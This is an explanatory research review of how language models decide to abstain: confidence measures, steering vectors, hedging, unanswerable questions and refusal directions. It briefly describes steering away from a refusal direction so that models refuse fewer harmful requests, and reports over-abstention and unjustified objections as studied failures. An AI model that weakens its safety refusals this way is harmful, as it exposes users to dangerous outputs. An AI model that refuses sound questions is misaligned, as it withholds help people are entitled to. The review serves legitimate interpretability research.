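Abstention rose when the researchers added the vector in one direction and fell when they added it in the other, and it changed steadily with the strength of the steering. This makes it unlikely that steering merely disrupted the model, since general damage would more probably have changed abstention the same way in both directions.

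### Did steering change the confidence or the threshold?

Adding the vector could have raised Gemma's confidence or lowered its confidence threshold for answering. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these possibilities. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable by multiplying the intervention's effect on that variable by the variable's effect on the outcome.

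The first intermediate variable was the change in the margin, which the researchers call confidence redistribution. Each unit of steering strength raised the margin by 0.107, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying these gives an effect of 0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of 0.82. The second was the change in the decision rule, meaning the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer. It accounted for 26.2% of the total effect. These shares barely changed when the researchers controlled for difficulty.

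These percentages are only approximate, because the direct and indirect effects in a logistic model don't have to add up to the total effect. The two variables were estimated to account for 93.3% of a total effect of 0.82, yet a direct effect of 0.32 remained after both were included.

A more serious difficulty is that the margin is almost the same thing as the decision. Gemma always output the most probable option, so it abstained when option 5 was more probable than any of the four answers, which made the margin negative. Any intervention that made Gemma abstain less had to raise the margin on some questions. Even if steering only made Gemma less likely to print the number 5, this analysis would show a redistribution of confidence. The 67.1% therefore can't show that steering worked through an estimate of correctness.

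### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the prompt told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if this was more than T%, and otherwise to output 5 to ask an all-knowing model for help. T varied from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. As T rose, all four models abstained more. GPT-4o's answers also became more accurate, by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in T.

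Abstention depended on the confidence measured in phase 1 as well as on the threshold T, which could raise abstention just because a larger number in the prompt makes a model more cautious. For GPT-4o, the fit scored 0.105 with the threshold alone, 0.141 with difficulty added, and 0.241 with confidence added instead of difficulty.

The models responded to both their confidence and the threshold, but most did not weight them equally, as following the instruction exactly would require. The ratio of the confidence weight to the threshold weight should be 1. It was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 0.66 for Gemma and 1.49 for Qwen, and the published coefficients imply about 1.8 for GPT-4o. Gemma therefore gave its confidence too little weight, and Qwen and GPT-4o gave theirs too much.

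Gemma's response also depended heavily on the wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced over 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not the only one that worked, but a user who wrote a single prompt might have seen no effect.

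Wang and colleagues found that models adapted much less when given a penalty for wrong answers instead of a confidence threshold. They tested models such as GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on three sets of science and maths questions, with penalties for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence did not change. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

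The models' stated confidence would have been useful if they had acted on it. Wang and colleagues applied the rule λ/(1 + λ) to each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. For GPT-5-nano on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, this raised the average score at high penalties from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

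The two results are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues gave each model a threshold, while the models in Wang and colleagues' study had to work one out from the penalty. The two studies also used different questions and models. A model that can follow a given threshold may not choose a sensible one when the penalty changes.

### A second kind of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its phase 1 answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They call this rating verbal confidence. The model gives it in reply to a direct question, so it differs from any doubt expressed in the wording of an ordinary answer.

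The ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for the confidence calculated from probabilities. Yet they helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities, difficulty, retrieval scores and wording. In Gemma, the ratings predicted abstention better than the probabilities did. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), so each contributed some information the other lacked.

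Gemma's internal state contained information about abstention that the two confidence measures missed. Even after the researchers had controlled for both measures, the state just before the model gave its phase 1 answer predicted whether it would abstain in phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77. The extra information did not seem to concern whether the answer was right, because a probe for correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51) after the researchers removed the part explained by the two measures.

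If confidence ratings barely track correctness but still predict abstention, they may measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in eight models, including four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence before learning that it would later have to commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. Their AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the decision in the four models without reasoning, and 0.16 higher in the reasoning models. For confidence calculated from probabilities, the two AUROCs were almost equal.

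Such a gap could appear even if the ratings tracked only correctness. Suppose a model's rating is simply its estimate of the chance that its answer is right, and the model abstains whenever the rating is below 70%. The rating then predicts abstention perfectly, but predicts correctness less well because some answers rated 60% are right and some rated 80% are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). This supports the view that the ratings partly reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer. The test assumes that the probabilities capture most of the information about correctness, which is doubtful for reasoning models because the ratings predicted correctness better than the probabilities did in four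 of seven comparisons on those models.

### What did the steering vector change?

The Gemma 3 experiment shows that a small change along one direction can greatly alter how often the model abstains. This shows that confidence drives abstention only if the direction represents confidence, which is uncertain because of how the researchers constructed it.

Gemma's average confidence in its best answer was 0.64 on the high-margin questions and 0.29 on the low-margin ones. Its average confidence in abstaining (option 5) was 0.12 on the high-margin questions, compared with 0.27 on the low-margin ones. The average margins therefore differed by 0.50, of which 0.35 came from the answers and 0.15 from the abstention option. A vector that contains this difference in abstention confidence could change how often Gemma abstains without changing any estimate of whether its answer is right.

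Kumaran and colleagues chose phase 2 states so that the steering vector would come from the setting in which they applied it. The drawback is that the phase 2 probabilities that defined the vector may already reflect the decision to answer or abstain. In their phase 4 analysis of GPT-4o, where the prompt contained an abstention option and a threshold, the probabilities of the four answers predicted abstention almost by themselves, and the threshold added little. They concluded that these phase 4 probabilities already reflected the decision.

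A cleaner vector would come from questions on which the model could not abstain. Kumaran built two such vectors for Gemma 4 31B, using its internal state just after it had answered and before the prompt mentioned abstention. One was the difference between the 100 answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 100 with the lowest. The other was the same difference, but with answers ranked by confidence calculated from probabilities. The two vectors overlapped moderately, so Kumaran removed the shared part and steered with the rest of each. Both changed how often Gemma 4 abstained on 200 test questions. Steering towards low confidence with the part specific to the ratings raised abstention, while steering towards high confidence lowered it only slightly, possibly because Gemma 4 already abstained rarely.

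This answers the objection about option 5, since that option did not exist when the states were recorded. It is still unclear how far the directions represent the chance of being right. In the same post-answer state, one probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and their directions were almost perpendicular. If the decision depended only on an estimate of correctness, the directions should have been more alike. Noise may explain some of the difference, because probes trained on 2,000 answers with thousands of numbers per state can have very different weights even when they track related properties. In Gemma 3, the directions for ratings and probabilities were too similar to separate (a cosine of about 0.80), so the original experiment could have changed either kind of confidence or both.

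The multiple-choice format limits the conclusion further. Every reply was a single number, and abstaining competed with the four answers for probability. In an ordinary conversation, a model has to recall a name or date without seeing it in a list, and it can abstain in many ways or halfway through a reply. Also, according to the phase 2 prompt, some questions might have no correct option, so choosing 5 could mean "none of these is right" rather than "I don't know".

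Kumaran removed that ambiguity by defining abstention as "I don't know", and found the gap between ratings and correctness on free-form questions too. But the steering experiment on Gemma 4 used the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. A test closer to ordinary use would take a confidence direction from free-form answers the model had to give, then steer with it on new questions the model could answer or decline in its own words.

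## What a model says about its own certainty

Users rarely ask a model for a confidence rating, so they usually have to judge its confidence from the wording of its answer, such as "It was 1955" or "It may have been 1955, but I'm not sure". The hedge in the second answer is a useful warning only if the model's confidence is lower for that answer than for answers it states without hedging.

### Honesty and correctness

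A model is honest about its uncertainty when the doubt it expresses matches the doubt it represents internally. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this faithful uncertainty. By this standard, a model should sound confident when it would probably give the same answer again, and hedge when it might contradict itself. Honesty in this sense doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model can be honest and still be wrong. It can also be dishonest without intending to deceive, for example by stating a correct answer with more confidence than it has.

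| Case | If asked again, the model would | Correct | Honest about its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess stated as fact | probably answer differently | Yes | No |
| Mistake stated as fact | give the same answer | No | Yes |
| Truth with a needless hedge | give the same answer | Yes | No |

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, give real examples of the first two cases. They asked Llama 3.1 8B ten times which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains. It gave ten different replies, including "Song of the Flea", "Song of the Dutch Sailors" and the correct answer, "Flight of the Bumblebee". A user who got the correct reply would have read a lucky guess stated as fact. When they asked it to divide a third by a half, it repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. Yona and colleagues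 call such an error an honest mistake and argue that only better knowledge can remove it. An example of the third case would be a model that always names Paris as the capital of France but writes "It might be Paris".

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Ji and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

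semantic uncertainty = −Σ p_k ln p_k

p_k is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10 (about 2.30) if they all differ in meaning. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about when McDonald's sold a million burgers.

| Meaning of the reply | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Unable to give the date | 4 |
| 1954 or 1955 | 3 |
| Asks which McDonald's the user means | 1 |
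| Describes McDonald's as a fast-food chain | 1 |
| Says who founded McDonald's | 1 |

The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.42. Putting 1954 and 1955 in separate groups instead of together would raise it to 1.61.

Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, score each answer from its wording, with abstentions given the maximum score of 1. On 50 answers, these scores correlated at 0.80 with the average ratings of four of the researchers.

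Verbal and semantic uncertainty were only moderately related. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 0.38 on NQ-Open (questions based on Wikipedia) and 0.05 on PopQA (questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure). The correlations are low partly because of how uncertainty is measured. If a model says "I don't know" all ten times, its semantic uncertainty is 0 because the answers all mean the same thing, but its verbal uncertainty is high. This counts as a mismatch even though the model has expressed its ignorance well. Llama abstained all ten times on 31% of the PopQA questions and only 1.4% of the TriviaQA ones.

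### A direction for verbal uncertainty

To find a direction for verbal uncertainty, the researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain, then selected questions whose answers scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.05. At each layer, the direction was the difference between the two groups' mean states at the last token of the question. From the middle layers on, the three datasets gave similar directions. Adding the direction increased hedging in the answers and subtracting it reduced hedging. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

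The cut-off of 0.9 affects what this direction represents. The judge's instructions assign a verbal uncertainty of only about 0.4 to an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think". The doubtful group therefore probably consisted mostly of abstentions, and the direction may represent declining to answer as much as hedging.

A hallucination is most likely when semantic uncertainty is high and verbal uncertainty is low, because the model is then guessing without expressing doubt. Ji and colleagues compared a simple classifier that used both measures with one that used only semantic uncertainty. Adding verbal uncertainty raised the AUROC in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but by very different amounts. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA it rose from 0.792 to 0.797, and for Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA it rose from 0.534 to 0.754, where verbal uncertainty alone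 scored 0.757. The researchers counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, so verbal uncertainty may help partly by predicting which questions the model will decline to answer.

### Matching the wording to the doubt

The intervention in Ji and colleagues' study adds doubt only where the wording seems too confident:

1. Sample ten answers, calculate the semantic uncertainty and divide it by ln 10, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.
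2. Score the verbal uncertainty of the model's usual answer on the same scale.
3. If the classifier predicts a hallucination, subtract the verbal from the semantic uncertainty and replace any negative result with 0.
4. Generate the answer again while adding the direction, multiplied by this gap, at every token in the chosen layers.

The McDonald's question has a scaled semantic uncertainty of 0.62. An answer of "1955" with no verbal uncertainty would get a push of 0.62, a hedged "1955" with a verbal uncertainty of 0.4 would get 0.22, and an abstention would get none. The paper caps the push at values from 0.4 for Mistral 7B to 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Caps above 1 would have no effect in the published formula, so the experiments probably scaled the gap as well.

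The table gives averages over the three datasets, before and after the intervention. The researchers counted every original wrong answer as confident.

| Model | Confident wrong | All wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
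| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, but much of the drop came from abstention. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell by 10.1 percentage points. Wrong answers that the model now hedged made up 3.4 of those points, and the other 6.7 were wrong answers it no longer gave, mostly because it abstained instead. The split was similar for Mistral. In Qwen, hedging accounted for more than half of the drop.

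On TriviaQA, steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions at the same strength also reduced its confident wrong answers, from 23.3% to 20.1%. The real direction reduced them to 19.0%, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on which direction was used. The real direction had a clearer advantage over random ones on NQ-Open (26.2% against 35.2%) and PopQA (21.6% against 28.8%).

In one example, a stronger push turned hedging into abstention. The question was which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, and the model's original answer, the Harlem River, was correct. With a push of 0.70, the model expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem. With a push of 1.4, it responded that it was unable to verify the name.

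Errors in measuring semantic uncertainty can also lead a model to withhold correct answers. Sampled answers about the 2013 Grand National all named the right horse, Auroras Encore, but gave different jockeys and finishing times. These differences raised the semantic uncertainty to 1.83, and after the intervention the model declined to name the winner, citing a lack of "real-time data access".

### Asking the model directly

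Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 2 the prompt "Are you sure you know the {entity_type} {entity_name}? Answer yes or no", with a player's name, for example, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Steering with the latents that affect abstention also changed this difference. The unknown-entity latent lowered it for known names, and the known-entity latent raised it slightly for unknown ones.

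Without steering, however, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. If it answers "Yes" when asked whether it knows a person, while its unknown-entity latent is active on the name, its answer does not match its internal state. The "Yes" might come from a general tendency to agree with yes-or-no questions. In that case, the size of the lean could still separate known names from unknown ones. For example, the difference might be 3 for known names and 1 for unknown ones, even though a user would see "Yes" every time.

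Confidence ratings draw on more specific information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when Gemma 3 27B forms its rating of an answer it has already given. Their evidence suggests that the model stores an evaluation at the first token after the answer and retrieves it later, rather than working out a rating only when asked. When they replaced the state at that token with one from a question the model had rated low, its rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Replacing the state at the next token had almost none of this effect. The stored state also explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not. However, Kumaran found that the ratings predict whether a model will stand by its answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct.

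### Style or information?

One objection to making a model hedge is that this changes its style without improving its knowledge. The results above fit this objection, since the share of correct answers fell slightly in all four models. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) give further support in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. They gave Qwen3-4B logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, so the right answer to "Is it in the blue box?" is that it might be. They then took puzzles where the model had wrongly expressed certainty and strengthened 20 features that promote words of doubt.

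| How the model could express doubt | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| A confidence rating below 5 out of 5 | 1 of 241 |

Strengthening the features produced hedges and abstentions, but the model still rated itself as certain. The researchers attribute this to its strong existing preference for a rating of 5, which had an average probability of 95%. They strengthened the features only on errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct, certain answers would have gained a needless hedge.

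A hedge can help the reader even if it adds nothing to the model's knowledge. Suppose a model gives ten answers, four of them wrong. If it hedges on those four and one correct answer, a reader who checks the five hedged answers will find every error. If it hedges on all ten, the hedges don't show the reader which to check. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a model that claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. They also argue that hedging keeps correct answers that the model would discard by abstaining. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

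This reply depends on models hedging in the right places, which current models don't do well. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing a key detail. The models hedged on only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

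Some of those unhedged errors may have been honest mistakes, so a test of honesty has to compare a model's wording with its own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for 13 models on 11 datasets. A model's "perhaps" can be informative even if people use the word differently, as long as the model uses it consistently. For each phrase, they therefore averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, estimated from how often other sampled answers contradicted them. GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets, so a user who learned what GPT-5 means by "I think" on one subject could be badly misled on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but it used all its phrases at nearly the same confidence,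 so users can learn little from its choice of phrase.

### Training models to report their uncertainty

Training can considerably improve the match between a model's stated confidence and its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to give a confidence score with each sentence. The model wrote several responses to each question, and the agreement between them was used to estimate its internal confidence. It received a higher reward when its stated scores were close to this estimate, and further rewards for correct answers and for scores that matched its accuracy.

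The model also predicts how faithful its scores are. If F is the share of sentences whose scores are close enough to the estimate and P is the model's prediction of F, the training calculates:

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. A perfect prediction doubles that advantage, while predicting 0.9 when the true share is 0.5 multiplies it by 1.84.

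The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, using a faithfulness measure on which 1 is perfect.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | 0.60 → 0.84 | 31% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before → after | 0.54 → 0.83 | 55% → 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |

After training, the two small models reported their uncertainty more faithfully than Gemini and GPT-5, which are much more knowledgeable and were given a prompt designed to improve their faithfulness. The self-prediction mattered most for Qwen, which scored only 0.51 when trained without it. These "after" figures are for numerical scores. The researchers used a separate Gemini model to rewrite the answers with hedges that matched the scores, so the trained models did not learn to choose those words themselves. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 and 0.83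 after the rewriting.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that training a model to state a confidence score after its reasoning sharpened an internal structure related to confidence that the pretrained model already had. Training a model to mark uncertain steps during its reasoning mainly changed its late layers.

Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to sound honestly uncertain from simple cues, such as always hedging when a question mentions a rare name. Liu and colleagues found improvement on subjects far from the training questions, including maths, which makes such a narrow cue unlikely, but broader cues about difficulty could carry over to those subjects. A good check would be to test whether a second model can predict the first model's internal confidence as well as the first model's own scores do, similar to the check Ashuach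 and colleagues used for probes.

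## Different reasons for declining: missing knowledge, unanswerable questions and safety

Doubt about a fact is only one reason for a model to decline. The table gives five.

| Reason | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | The birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B | Admits that the model doesn't know |
| The passage lacks the answer | A passage places Norman architecture before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic | Points out that the passage doesn't cover this |
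| Ambiguous question | "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" | Asks which film the user means |
| False premise | "Why did Einstein win a Nobel Prize for relativity?" | Corrects the premise |
| Harmful request | A tutorial on picking the lock of a front door | Declines, even if the model knows how |

The architecture question appears in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026). The film and lock examples come from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026).

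More knowledge would help a model answer a question about Barnhorst, but not one that has no answer. If a model used the same signal whenever it declined, changing that signal to reduce hallucinations would also change how the model handles ambiguous questions and harmful requests.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

Lavi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question, and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They used four datasets, and half the questions in each were unanswerable.

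They first computed a difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions at every layer, for each token that follows the user's instruction and precedes the reply. They then added each of these candidate directions to the model's state and calculated a steering score:

steering score = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". For a single question, raising p from 20% to 90% raises the score from −1.4 to 2.2. The researchers kept the highest-scoring candidate, which always came from a layer near the middle of the model.

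They then used this direction, with a cut-off, to classify new questions. They graded the classifications by average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. A perfect score is 100%, and tossing a coin scores about 50% on these datasets. The directions averaged 84% for Llama and 82% for Gemma, while the models' own replies averaged 72% and 76%. The models' states therefore contained information about answerability that their replies did not reflect.

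A direction from one dataset usually worked on the others, but often needed a new cut-off. For example, Llama's direction from SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia passages) scored only 49% on MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts. With a cut-off chosen on labelled MuSiQue questions, it scored 77%, the same as MuSiQue's own direction. The direction still separated the two kinds of question, but all the projections had shifted, so using it on a new source of questions would require some labelled examples to set the cut-off.

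Steering with the direction had a large effect on abstention:

| Steering | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards abstention | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Strongest push towards answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The strongest steering towards abstention almost erased the difference between the two kinds of question. These figures are also a weak test of what the direction represents, because Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its ability to make the model output "un" and measured its effect on the same validation questions they had used to choose it. The transfer between datasets is better evidence that the direction tracks answerability.

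With new cut-offs, the directions also scored 71% to 79% on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include subjective and philosophical ones. They scored only 59% to 62% on CREPE, a set of real forum questions, some with false premises. Models may represent false premises only weakly, or differently from information missing from a passage.

### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

A signal that an answer will be wrong does not necessarily show that the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared the two in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 2B on SelfAware, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

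| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence here comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the answerability score comes from a probe on the model's internal state before it answers. Confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or answers to unanswerable questions, and it was nearly the same for those last two groups. The probe separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones but gave correct and wrong answers almost the same score. The other four models showed a similar pattern. A developer who filters answers by confidence alone will therefore let through many answers to unanswerable questions.

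The probe's AUROC for answerability was 0.97 to 0.99, but SelfAware makes the task easy. A classifier that used only the words in the question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones and cover different subjects.

CREPE is a harder test because all its questions come from the same forum. On it, the word classifier fell to 0.59 and the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73, while differences in means scored 0.74 to 0.78. Classifiers trained on the models' confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, so the models were about as confident when a premise was false as when it was sound. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound scored no higher than 0.67.

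Wagner then told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones, in one case claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner used the probe to select which questions got this instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%.

About a quarter of CREPE's questions have a false premise. At those rates, giving the instruction with every question in a set of 1,000 from CREPE would produce about 185 justified objections and 428 unjustified ones. Using the probe would produce about 105 of each, which is a clear improvement, though half of the objections would still be mistaken.

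### Matched pairs

A difference in means captures every average difference between two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to declining. Researchers who study safety refusal have often taken harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another, so the two sets may also differ in subject and style.

Itai and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using matched pairs. They had a language model turn each question into a template, with a slot for the part that gives a reason to decline, and then fill the slot with a phrase of the opposite kind.

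| Cause | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (fictional) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

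They computed a direction for each cause from 64 pairs in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and tested it on another 128 pairs. Adding a direction generally made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effects were strongest in the middle layers, and random directions had no clear effect. In one example, the model was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without being told which bill, and it confidently answered 1940. When steered with the ambiguity direction, it noted during its reasoning that several bills could fit, and asked which one the user meant.

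Directions from unrelated datasets had consistently smaller effects than those from matched pairs. A toy example shows why. Suppose the first number in a state represents the reason for declining and the second represents writing style. Matched pairs might differ by (3, 0) on average, while two unrelated datasets differ by (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, these directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A push of 16 along the first direction moves the state 16 towards declining, while the same push along the second moves it only 9.6 towards declining and also changes the style by 12.8.

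The comparison somewhat favours the matched directions, because the researchers tested both kinds of direction on matched pairs. The matching is also imperfect, since prompts about a lock and a meal plan differ in more than harmfulness. The direction for missing knowledge may only track whether a name looks invented, because all the unknown names were fictional.

Steering for one cause also affected others. The ambiguity direction changed how the model handled fictional names but not harmful requests, while the other two directions affected all three causes. In one case, steering against the harm direction caused a hallucination when the model was asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model had not recalled any such character before steering, but afterward it named an invented actress.

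Some of this spillover may come from overlap between the directions. Itai and colleagues measured this overlap as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These values are small but larger than those for random directions in this model, which are typically within about 0.02 of zero. With a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 along the harm direction also moves the state by about 3 along the missing-knowledge direction. This figure is rough because the two directions came from slightly different layers, but even small pushes along the matched directions had a noticeable effect.

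### A component shared by three kinds of unanswerable question

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate what different causes of abstention have in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, they found one direction each for passages that lack the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. The cosine similarities between the three directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57.

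They then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction v that best fits all three. It maximises the sum:

(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + (d₃ · v)²

Each d is one of the original directions, scaled to length 1. The sum would be 3 if the directions were identical and 1 if they were perpendicular, so v would account for between a third and all of the total. If every pair had a cosine of 0.4, the share would be 60%. The measured shares were 55% to 67%, so a good deal is still specific to each kind of question.

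Lim and colleagues tested the shared direction by steering models along it on answerable questions that the models had been answering. Abstention rose from zero to between 78% and 100% on the three source tests, and to between 88% and 93% on TriviaQA, which they had not used to find the direction. A random direction of the same strength raised it to 13% at most. They did not check how many of the original answers were correct, so the results don't show how much of the new abstention was over-abstention.

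Some of the replies counted as abstentions were hallucinations. The language model that judged the replies counted any rejection of a question's premise as an abstention, whether or not the rejection was correct. For example, one question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra did). With steering, Llama replied that there was no record of any famous person who had, and Gemma replied that neither man had children. On the source tests, only 28% of Qwen's replies abstained without giving an answer. Another 60% both abstained and gave an answer, and nearly all of those rejected the premise.

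The direction also affected small talk, where there is nothing to abstain from. Llama normally gave a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?", but when steered, it said there was no previous conversation or context. On 50 conversational openers, abstention rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. The shared component may therefore be a general tendency to withhold the expected reply rather than a signal that a question lacks an answer.

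### Abstention and safety refusal

The best-known direction for declining comes from safety research. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

Later studies differ on how closely this direction aligns with abstention. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) found the two nearly perpendicular, while *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them strongly aligned.

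| Study | Models | Cosine between abstention and safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average across layers, 0.18 at most |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 in Llama, up to 0.68 in Gemma |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and retrained versions of each | 0.70 to 0.79 at the most aligned layer |

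The choice of model probably explains little of this gap, since three of the studies used Llama models of the same size and almost the same version. The choice of prompts matters more. Son and colleagues wrote sets of four similar prompts, with two that the model should decline, such as requests for the phone numbers of a fictional person and a real private person, and two that it could properly answer. They kept only the 213 sets in which all six models declined the first two and answered the others. Each of their directions therefore includes the change from answering to declining. Both Itai and colleagues and Lim and colleagues grouped prompts by whether the model should decline, regardless of whether it did, so their directions may contain less of that change.

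The similar prompts may also have raised the cosine because a request for a fictional person's phone number could resemble a privacy violation, and the model might then decline partly for safety reasons.

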